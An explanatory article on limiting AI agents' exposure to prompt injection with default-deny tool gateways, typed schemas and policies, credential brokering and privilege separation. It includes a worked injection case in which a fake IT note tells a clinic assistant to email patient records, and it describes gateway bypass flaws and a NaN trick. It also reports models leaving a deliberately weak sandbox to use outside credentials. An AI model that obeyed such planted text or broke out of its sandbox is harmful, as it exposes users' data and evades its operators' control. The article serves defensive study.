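# Default-deny tools, per-request context and secret brokering as limits on AI agents

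## What are these three limits, and why enforce them outside the model?

Default-deny tools, per-request context and secret brokering are security measures for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and reports the result, and they repeat this until the task is done. Many agents read email, web pages and documents from strangers, who can plant text in them that the model follows as though its user had written it. No training method yet rules this out. The three measures leave the model unchanged and use ordinary software around it to restrict what a hijacked agent can reach.

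### The agent loop and how a message can redirect it

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that reads patients' messages and books appointments. The program around the model offers it four tools, which are functions the program runs when the model calls them. One opens a patient's record, one lists free slots, one books a slot and one sends email. A patient writes that she cannot make Thursday and would like to come next week. The program assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives to produce its next step, here the clinic's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the patient's message. The model calls the slot-listing tool, and the program runs the call and adds the free times to the context. The model then calls the booking tool for Tuesday at ten and, after the booking is confirmed, calls the email tool to notify the patient. *Systems Security Foundations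 for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general this way, as models that call tools repeatedly to complete a task that a user has stated in everyday language.

Now suppose another message contains a request for an appointment, followed by a paragraph formatted like a note from the clinic's IT department. The paragraph contains instructions to open the records of everyone who visited this week and email them to an outside address before booking. It enters the context as text, like everything else there. If the model follows the instructions, it produces calls to the record and email tools, and the program runs them because they are well-formed and the agent has permission to open records and send email. The model may then book the appointment, so the staff see a completed request and nothing odd.

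This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that come from text in a message, document or web page rather than from its user. The text can be invisible to people. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a research paper containing white text on a white background, which human readers miss but an agent reads when it summarises the paper.

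Tools and memory make the problem worse than for a plain chatbot. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a stateless model takes one input and returns one output, so filters on the input and output can cover it. An agent plans over many steps, keeps state between them and can call tools such as web browsers or payment systems, and each of these abilities gives an attacker more to exploit.

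### What each limit does

Security engineers use the term blast radius for the damage a compromise makes possible, meaning everything an attacker who controls the agent can read, change or send, and for how long. For the clinic's assistant, this includes every patient record and the ability to email any address. If the program has pasted the booking system's password into the context, the blast radius also includes that system until someone changes the password. If the assistant has persistent memory, meaning stored text from earlier sessions that the program puts back into later contexts, the attacker's paragraph can keep influencing the assistant long after the staff have deleted the message.

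Default-deny tools confine the agent to an explicit list of typed tools, and software refuses every other action. A typed tool has a declared name and declared argument types, which software checks before anything runs. Per-request context means software builds a new context for each request and destroys it afterwards, so nothing carries over through the agent. Secret brokering keeps credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that prove to a service that a caller may act) on a server that attaches them to approved requests, so the agent never holds them.

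A tool gateway, which is software between the agent and the services it uses, checks each call against a policy. The policy is a set of machine-readable rules specifying which agent may call which tool, on which data and under which conditions. In the clinic, the policy might allow one tool that shows free slots and one that books a slot for the patient who wrote the message. The assistant then can't send the email requested in the IT-department paragraph, because no listed tool can send it. The context contains no password or other patients' messages, and it disappears along with the paragraph when the request ends. The attacker can still get the assistant to book a pointless appointment, because the assistant has to be able to book appointments.

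These limits take effort and make the agent somewhat less useful, so they make most sense where mistakes can do serious harm. Here, a setting is sensitive if the agent can reach confidential records or take irreversible actions, or if the organisation has legal duties over what happens. A clinic can restore an appointment that its assistant wrongly cancelled, but it cannot take back a diagnosis emailed to a stranger. A bank may never get a transfer back. A government office may have to account to a court for who opened a file and on what authority, even when an agent opened it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory human approval for much the same actions: payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations.

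### Where the ideas come from

None of the three limits began with AI. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share, and several of them reappear in these limits almost unchanged. Default deny is a newer name for one of them, fail-safe defaults, which means that a system grants access only where a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this because a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that may go unnoticed.

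Least privilege holds that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. It governs what goes into an agent's policy. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, which in turn requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. A tool gateway that some calls can bypass doesn't meet this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that information can pass between users through any mechanism they share. An agent that serves all of a clinic's patients from one running memory is such a mechanism. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

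The other ancestor is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers who ran it could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

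Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Making the compiler check for the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and a list of all their names would have needed updating indefinitely. Hardy said the compiler "serves two masters": it had authority from both the customer and the company and could not keep the two apart. A program is now called a confused deputy if someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they themselves lack. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that customers could pass on only the access they already had.

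The clinic's assistant closely fits this description because it has the clinic's authority over the records and acts on text that patients write. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security vendor, draws the same parallel and predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler because it receives the attacker's words and the owner's words in one body of text. The compiler received the file name separately, so a programmer could have attached a rule to it.

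### The argument that a model cannot guard itself

The main argument for putting the limits outside the model rests on that mixing of instructions and data. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, explain that a typical agent program joins trusted instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The markers that label text as coming from the system or the user are tokens too, and an attacker can type them. Any rule the model has learned for telling commands from data therefore works on the content of the text, part of which the attacker writes. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that for any such rule, some text exists that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. The same is true of a second model that screens the first one's input, and of a sentence in the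 prompt that names the tools the model may use.

Older systems solved their versions of the problem by taking the decision away from content. A processor does not inspect bytes to guess whether they are a program; it consults a permission attached to that region of memory. Databases accept a command through one channel and the user's values through another. The equivalent for agents, in Bhattarai and Vu's design, is a gate that computes a function

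$$\sigma(a, p, c) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

where $a$ is an action from a finite list, $p$ its typed parameters and $c$ the circumstances of the request, such as who the user is and which session the request belongs to. The model proposes an action, the gate evaluates $\sigma$, and a trusted adapter makes the real call only if the answer is "allow". If $\sigma$ is deterministic, contains no language model, has no errors and sits on every path to the services, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that $\sigma$ denies. Persuasive text can still change what the model proposes.

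Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar position from the engineering side. A guard that denies forbidden access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search systematically for those failures. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic component, and they describe eleven attacks on real agent products to show that the concern is practical. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Willison (2025) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

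The argument proves less than its tone suggests. Bhattarai and Vu's proof is a sketch, and it gives no way to tell whether "non-zero probability" means one in ten or one in ten billion. They say that they do not predict the compromise of every deployment. Their guarantee for the gate also covers only what the policy forbids, so an agent with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

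Writing the policy is hard, too. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a code-hosting service. The right policy would let the agent open only that issue and write only in its comment box, and nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. The agent also can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because it needs to follow some of them, such as those in a tool's manual. Enforcement outside the model therefore replaces an unpredictable failure of the model with a possible failure of the policy. This is an improvement because people can read, test and correct a policy, though doing so takes work.

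### The reply from better models

Meanwhile the models have improved quickly. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. By July 2026, on a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder also reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios with Opus 5 as a browser agent. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier's sentence was a fair summary in August 2025, but anyone repeating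 it today should say what attack success rate they would accept as secure.

Attack success rates vary widely between settings, which the averages don't show, so a buyer who reads only the best figure learns little about their own setting. TechRepublic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol typed directly by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content as in the clinic, succeeded 3.77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts, or 57.1% for 200 with Anthropic's extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 4.8, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding and 2.09% with safeguards, but VentureBeat puts the browser figure at about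 31% before safeguards.

What a small rate means depends on how often attackers try. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand and a thousand malicious messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Evidently some scenarios resist every attempt and others fail early. This helps defenders whose setting is one of the resistant ones, but a weakness that one attacker finds may well be exploitable at every other clinic that runs the same model.

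These rates are per attack. Most messages to a clinic contain no attack, so the rate per request is far lower. However, a perfect score doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of independent cases, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for attacks that work rather than choosing them at random.

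Models also cross boundaries when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and gave them more than 1,800 problems, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, or more than fifty, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

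The argument that better models resist hijacking shows that training helps, and it weakens the case for heavy restrictions on agents that handle nothing important. It is less persuasive for the clinic, where a single successful hijack could expose every record the agent can open, however rare hijacks are. The clinic can use a model that is harder to hijack and also enforce limits outside it to reduce the harm from any hijack that succeeds.

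### How tests score a defence

Researchers score defences on two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Either number is misleading on its own, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

The standard example is *AgentDojo*, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has its own tools, user tasks (such as "How many appointments do I have today?") and attacker goals (such as sending a security code to an outside address). There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment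 gives 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email or on a web page. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They measure utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.

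The 2024 scores are for models that have long since been replaced, but they show why utility and attack success rate should be read together. A classifier that scanned tool results and stopped the agent at any sign of injection raised so many false alarms that utility dropped sharply. A tool filter did better, bringing the attack success rate down to 7.5%. It had the model choose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted text, and blocked all others afterwards. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the user's task and the attacker's goal required the same tools. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, in part because weak models failed at the attacker's task as readily as at the user's, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of a weak model.

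AgentDojo remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairings. This version also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent could achieve it at all. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of the tools and reports both numbers on AgentDojo. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer test with longer tasks that include third-party instructions the agent ought to follow, so an agent that treats every outside instruction as an attack loses utility.

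The original AgentDojo gave the agent one task at a time, so it didn't test attacks that persist in memory from one task to the next. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that if a user sets several tasks in a row without clearing the context, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task brings the tools the attack needs.

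## How does a tool gateway that denies by default work?

The builder of a gate like Bhattarai and Vu's has to decide where the gate gets its facts, because an attacker may have influenced anything the model supplies. Many gateways work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Under MCP, the program around the model sends a server one message to ask which tools it offers and another to call a tool. A gateway sits between the program and the server and handles both kinds of message.

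### One call from start to finish

Suppose a patient logs in to the clinic's website and asks the assistant to move her appointment. The website's password check establishes who she is before any model runs. The clinic's software creates a signed token that names the assistant, its role and the patient. The program around the model attaches this token, which the model cannot change, to every message it sends the gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the same arrangement in a commercial gateway whose users include online shops. There, a customer's tier comes from a signed token, while the quantity ordered comes from the model and needs checking.

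In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) adds a step in which the gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The services behind the gateway then allow only actions permitted to both, which removes the excess authority that makes a confused deputy dangerous.

The program next asks for the tool list. The gateway verifies the token's signature, looks up the role and returns only the tools that the policy permits. AWS's gateway omits any tool that the policy would refuse regardless of its arguments. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) allows the list to depend on the caller's authorisation but not on earlier requests over the same connection, so an agent cannot lengthen its list by making other calls first.

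The model now reads the tool descriptions and proposes a call with a tool name and some arguments. The gateway checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the declared types. Then it evaluates the policy, using the identity from the token and the argument values from the model. In Cedar, the policy language that AWS developed, a call that matches no rule fails, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, so the order of the rules makes no difference. A policy may also send some calls to a person for approval. Podala Narasimha's gateway holds such a call and ties the approval to a fingerprint of the tool name and arguments, so the agent can't use it for a different call.

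If the policy allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the service and passes the result back to the agent. Some gateways also rewrite requests and responses on the way. If the policy denies the call, the service never receives it and the agent gets an error. The gateway logs the decision either way. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy called ARM that logs the result from each layer of its policy and keeps a separate record of every denied action. Those records help defenders, since a burst of refusals often means that an injection is under way. The error message also helps an attacker steering the agent, because it reveals something about the policy.

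The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the services. Podala Narasimha's design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its network rules let the agent reach only the gateway, the model and a name-lookup service. Kubernetes' own control interface applies overlapping rules, in case someone steals a token and goes around the gateway. The design is careful, but the paper reports no measurements to test it.

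An omission in the paper's example policy shows how default deny handles mistakes. One rule lets the agent restart or resize services in production if a person approves. A table elsewhere in the paper lets the agent do the same in development without approval, but the policy has no rule for that case, so the gateway would refuse the request. A developer would soon notice the refusal and complain, much as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted.

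### Why hiding a tool is not enough

A filtered list keeps the model from choosing a forbidden tool by accident, but the model can still write the name of a tool that isn't on the list. It may invent a plausible name, or an attacker may supply the real one, which is easy to find if the tool server is public software. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, therefore builds a gateway that checks permission again when a call arrives.

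Developers have left this check out of real products. In May 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) disclosed a flaw in an MCP server for managing Kubernetes. The server had three settings meant to restrict the agent, for example to read-only tools. It applied them when it listed tools but not when it ran them, so anyone who knew a tool's name could call it. The advisory describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic". An administrator who tested the settings only by looking at the list would not have found the flaw.

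Two other flaws from 2026 show that the timing and precision of the check also matter. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44998* concerns OpenClaw, a popular agent program, which filtered its tools against the policy and then added some bundled tools, so those tools bypassed every restriction. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) concerns Envoy AI Gateway, which ignored the message format's rule that field names are case-sensitive. If a gateway and the server behind it interpret a message differently, the gateway may approve one call while the server runs another that the gateway never checked.

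### Typed does not mean scoped

Here is a schema, the machine-readable declaration of a tool's arguments, for a tool that opens a patient's record in the clinic:

```json
{
  "name": "read_record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P[0-9]{6}$" }
    },
    "required": ["patient_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
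}
```

The tool's schema accepts only a letter P followed by six digits and rejects extra arguments. But every patient in the clinic has a number of this form, so a hijacked model can go through the numbers one by one, pass the type check on each call, and access every record.

A policy can narrow it to one. In Cedar, the rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
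  action == AgentCore::Action::"read_record",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("patient_id") &&
  context.input.patient_id == principal.getTag("patient_id")
};
```

The values under `principal` come from the signed token, and those under `context.input` come from the model. If the two patient numbers differ, no rule permits the call and the gateway refuses it. A simpler fix is to delete `patient_id` from the schema and have the server fill it in from the token, so the model doesn't choose the number. Either way, the agent reaches one record per request. The number in the token has to come from the login, because if the clinic's software copied it from the message text, the attacker could still choose it.

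The same gap appears wherever a harmful value has the same type as a harmless one. Setting a service to run zero copies shuts it down, but zero is a valid integer. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes export and import tools that let the model name the host they connect to. The server attached its own access token to every request, so an attacker who controlled that text argument could have the token sent to a machine they chose.

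Identifiers that a server issues for later use need the same care. For example, an MCP server that keeps a shopping basket gives the model a basket number, which the model passes back with each call. The Model Context Protocol specification calls such a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check on every call that the caller may use it. Unlike Hardy's capability, a basket number doesn't authorise anything. The Agentic AI Foundation gives developers the same warning about a cart number.

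Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe may do more on its own servers, which the audit did not cover. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's standard path did not block a call that changed the payout account to the attacker's.

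Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, denied the same call. It checks in turn whether the policy lists the tool, whether restricted arguments have approved values, whether any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling, and whether the request carries a key that stops the same payment from running twice. It refuses the call if any check fails or if the gate itself has an error. None of 48 prepared bypass attempts succeeded against the current version. One had worked against an earlier prototype by giving the amount as NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". Checking whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false, so the prototype let the payment through.

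In another test, a model playing the attacker was given the reasons for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. These samples are small, and the same person wrote the gate and the attacks. Even with no false refusals in ten calls, the true false-refusal rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

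A fixed list of approved values works for a shop that always pays out to one account, but less well for a bank customer who may want to pay someone for the first time. *ToolFence* (2026) handles this by having a separate model set the exact value of each sensitive argument before any untrusted text arrives. That model reads only the customer's request and the tool descriptions, and each approval covers a single use. Mellafe Zuvic would reject this, on the principle that no part of a policy may come from a model's output at any stage. That stricter rule also protects against a model that has been tampered with, whereas ToolFence depends on being able to trust the model that sets the values. But ToolFence can authorise a payment that the operator could not have foreseen.

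### What *Prompts Don't Protect* measured

Listing the permitted tools in the prompt and asking the model to use only those would take less effort than running a gateway. Uppala tested how well this works, using a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool had a label such as "payments" or "identity". Uppala then wrote 200 tasks in which the tool that best fits the request lies outside the agent's permitted area. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation openly, a quarter implied it, a quarter claimed special authority and a quarter led up to it with a harmless first step. For example, an agent for customer records was asked to update a client's record and charge the client's card for a renewal.

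For each task, the model was given between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one. Uppala compared three conditions: no guidance, a system prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, and a gateway that removed the forbidden tools from the list before it reached the model. In a separate run of 140 ordinary requests that the agent was allowed to fulfil, the models could choose not to call a tool. The table gives both sets of results.

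| Model | Condition | Forbidden tool called (200 adversarial tasks) | Ordinary request fulfilled (140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No guidance | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| | List in prompt | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| | Gateway | 0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No guidance | 66.0% | 73.6% |
| | List in prompt | 4.0% | 77.9% |
| | Gateway | 0% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No guidance | 68.5% | 16.4% |
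| | List in prompt | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| | Gateway | 0% | 18.6% |

The fair test is the condition in which the prompt told the models which tools were off limits, and there they called a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of cases. The figures without guidance mean little, because nobody had told the models about the restrictions and they chose the tool that fitted the request, as they should. Claims of authority were particularly effective against Haiku, which went along with 96% of them without guidance and 22% when the prompt prohibited it. Llama dropped from 84% to 4% on the same tasks.

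Forcing the models to call a tool probably raised all these rates, since they could not decline. All three models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a current model. The differences between models matter more, because an operator who relies on the prompt would have to measure compliance again with every new model. Uppala also estimates that a prompt covering 500 tools would need about 25,000 tokens in every request.

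The gateway would score 0% with any model and under any attack, because the test counts calls to forbidden tools and the gateway has removed all of those from the model's choices. The score confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't measure how much harm the gateway prevents. An agent with the wrong permissions would also score 0%. Uppala's gateway grants tools by label, so an agent with the "payments" label gets every payments tool and may refund any customer any amount. The design also assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the tokens or planted instructions in the tool descriptions.

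Llama's fulfillment rate on ordinary requests was 8.5 percentage points higher with the gateway than with no guidance, while Qwen's was 10.7 points lower. The gateway refused no permitted call, so Qwen's drop must come from how the model behaved with a shorter list, which Uppala does not explain further. Haiku fulfilled fewer than a fifth of the requests in every condition, so its results provide little evidence of how much the gateway reduces fulfillment.

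Uppala also made 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil, where the right response is to call nothing. Qwen called nothing in 86% of cases with the gateway and 35% with the prompt, Haiku in 99% with either, and Llama in only 29% and 13%. Llama therefore usually called a permitted tool that could not do the job, even behind the gateway. An unnecessary call to a tool that sends messages or changes records can do harm even though the policy allows it.

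Filtering the tool list adds little delay. Over 1,000 requests on a single machine, the gateway took 1.5 milliseconds at the median and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile to prepare a filtered list, while a model typically takes between half a second and thirty seconds to reply. Looking up tools in a database took most of the gateway's time. Uppala did not time the second check, which happens when a tool is called. A busy gateway across a network would also be slower.

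### Letting only numbers and choices through

The gateway limits what a hijacked model can do, and types can also help prevent the hijack if software applies them to what the model reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but cannot act, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions without seeing that text. Earlier designs of this kind let nothing readable pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one, so the privileged model could not base a decision on what a message contained. This design lets four types pass: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance.

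In the clinic, the quarantined model might read a patient's message and return one of four request types (book, move, cancel or other) and one of forty time slots. The message could contain the paragraph that pretends to come from the IT department, and the paragraph could take over the quarantined model completely. The privileged model would still receive only a request type and a slot. If the fields of such a handoff have $n_1, \dots, n_k$ possible values, the attacker can choose between at most

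$$n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k$$

different messages to the privileged model. Here that is 4 × 40 = 160, and none of them contains an instruction to email anyone's records.

This guarantees that no sentence written by the attacker reaches the model that chooses the actions. The guarantee holds for any model and any wording of the attack, as long as software enforces the types. Long lists of numbers could encode text, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. A cautious designer would also limit the range of every number, since a single unlimited integer can encode a whole paragraph.

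Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three agents. The first shopped online, where product reviews could contain injections. The quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for how favourable and how relevant it was, and the privileged model received the median scores. The attack success rate fell from 31.7% to zero, and the share of correct purchases stayed about the same (21.8% before, 22.4% after). The second agent arranged meetings by email and received only a list of proposed time slots. It leaked private calendar entries in 63% of attacked conversations without the defence and in none with it. It successfully arranged 91% of meetings with the defence, compared with 90% before.

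The third agent fixed software bugs, and the method made it much less effective. The quarantined model could report only the category of bug, the likely extent of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious-looking code. The attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs the agent fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. People who report bugs explain what they expected, what happened instead and how to reproduce it, and the quarantined model could pass on very little of that.

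The same applies to any task where the acting model needs to read the text itself. A clinic could book appointments this way, but it couldn't have the privileged model answer a patient's question about her medication. For text that only has to be moved, the design offers opaque variables, which the privileged model can pass along without reading. The meeting agent uses one to copy the other person's description of the meeting into the calendar. But the agent reads the calendar when it arranges the next meeting, and unless the software treats that description as untrusted, an attacker's text then reaches the agent by a route that the types don't restrict. The experiments don't test this case.

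Types also don't make the values true. A hijacked reader can give a bad product 10 out of 10, and Jacob and colleagues leave such deception outside their guarantee. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) exploited the same weakness in CaMeL, another design that separates a planning model from a reading model. A homeowner asked the assistant to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced her ID with another. The assistant followed the correct plan and called the correct tool with an argument of the correct type, but gave the wrong person access. In the clinic, a hijacked reader could return "cancel" instead of "move". If the server also sets the patient based on the login used to send the message, the attacker can only cancel one of that patient's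 appointments.

### Rules about attributes and rules about flows

Large organisations usually describe agents and tools by attributes, such as role, sensitivity or the origin of data, and write rules about those attributes rather than a separate rule for every agent and tool. This is attribute-based access control, and Uppala's labels are a simple case. Access control is mandatory when an administrator sets the rules and neither users nor programs can relax them. A system can be both attribute-based and mandatory, and two recent systems for agents are described as both.

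*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making the rules easy to deploy. A developer adds about ten lines of code to an agent, which then sends each proposed call to a central server and follows the server's decision to allow it, deny it or wait for a person. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and what has already happened in the session. The administrator can write them in a web form and see afterwards which rule decided each call. The server can also consult a language model, but decisions that depend on the model lack the certainty that Bhattarai and Vu wanted from a gate without one. Luo and colleagues report no experiments, so it is not yet known how well AgentGuard stops attacks.

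Ji and colleagues' SEAgent allows or denies a call based on where its information came from. It builds a graph of each request as it runs, adding an arrow whenever data or a message passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Its rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside text to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity, however many steps lie between. A rule about single calls would miss this, because reading a web page and changing a setting may each be fine on their own. The graph also exposes confused deputies among agents, as when a search agent asks the smart-lock agent to open the door.

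On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different test, API-Bank, and not on the AgentDojo tasks. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. In a version with longer conversations, the share of correct tool calls dropped from 73.0% to 68.3% overall, and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools.

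SEAgent is less strict than the word "mandatory" suggests. A user who gets a warning can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, the opposite of default deny, so a path that the administrator forgot stays open. Its protection also depends heavily on the labels. If the clinic's assistant fetches patients' messages with a tool labelled as a source of unchecked outside text, and the booking tool is labelled moderately sensitive, SEAgent will block every appointment that a patient asks for. If someone relabels the booking tool as low in sensitivity, the appointments go through, but so do any bookings that an attacker requests in a message.

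## How much harm do tool limits prevent, and how much work do they block?

When a rule can only allow or refuse a whole call, sometimes neither option is good, as with SEAgent's labels and the clinic's bookings. A gateway can also let a call through with changes, narrowing the agent's request and removing parts of the answer. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured both the harm such a gateway prevents and the work it blocks. They call their method out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE) because the rules stay outside the text that the model reads. All four authors work at Redpanda, a data company with a commercial interest in the result. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026), describes a Redpanda product that includes such a gateway.

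### How OBPE narrows a call

OBPE combines two policies. The owner of a data source, such as the clinic's records office, writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do with the data. The team that builds an agent can write the second, which applies only to that agent and can only remove permissions.

Suppose the records office lets agents list appointments with the patient's name, the time and the doctor, but without the reason for the visit. A team building an assistant for one doctor adds that its agent may list only that doctor's appointments, at most 100 at a time. If the agent sends a query $q$ and asks for up to $n$ records, the gateway replaces the query, the limit and the list of returned fields with

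$$q \wedge t, \qquad \min(n, 100), \qquad F_S \cap F_A.$$

Here $t$ is the condition "this doctor only", $F_S$ is the set of fields that the owner permits and $F_A$ the set that the agent's own policy permits. Adding a condition, taking the smaller limit and keeping only the shared fields can each only shrink the result, and they give the same result in any order. From this, Millstone and colleagues prove that

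$$\mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\Pi_S),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(\Pi_S)$ is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy allows by itself and $\mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A})$ the set that remains once the agent's policy applies too. A careless agent builder can therefore make an agent less useful, but can't give it access that the owner withheld. The proof assumes that the gateway knows which agent is calling, sees every call and has a correct map of the service's data. It also can't help if the owner's policy is too generous.

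Each call first reaches a gate that permits, defers or denies it. If the two policies disagree, the stricter outcome applies. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent, such as a manager's approval, and the service receives nothing in the meantime. For a permitted call, the gateway sends the narrowed request and filters the response before the model sees it. It drops the records that the policy excludes, removes forbidden fields from the rest, and masks sensitive content in the remaining fields, such as anything in a free-text comment that looks like a password. The gateway drops records first because the rule for keeping a record may depend on a field that the agent must not see.

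Removing a field guarantees that its value is absent from that response, while pattern masking hides only values that match its patterns.

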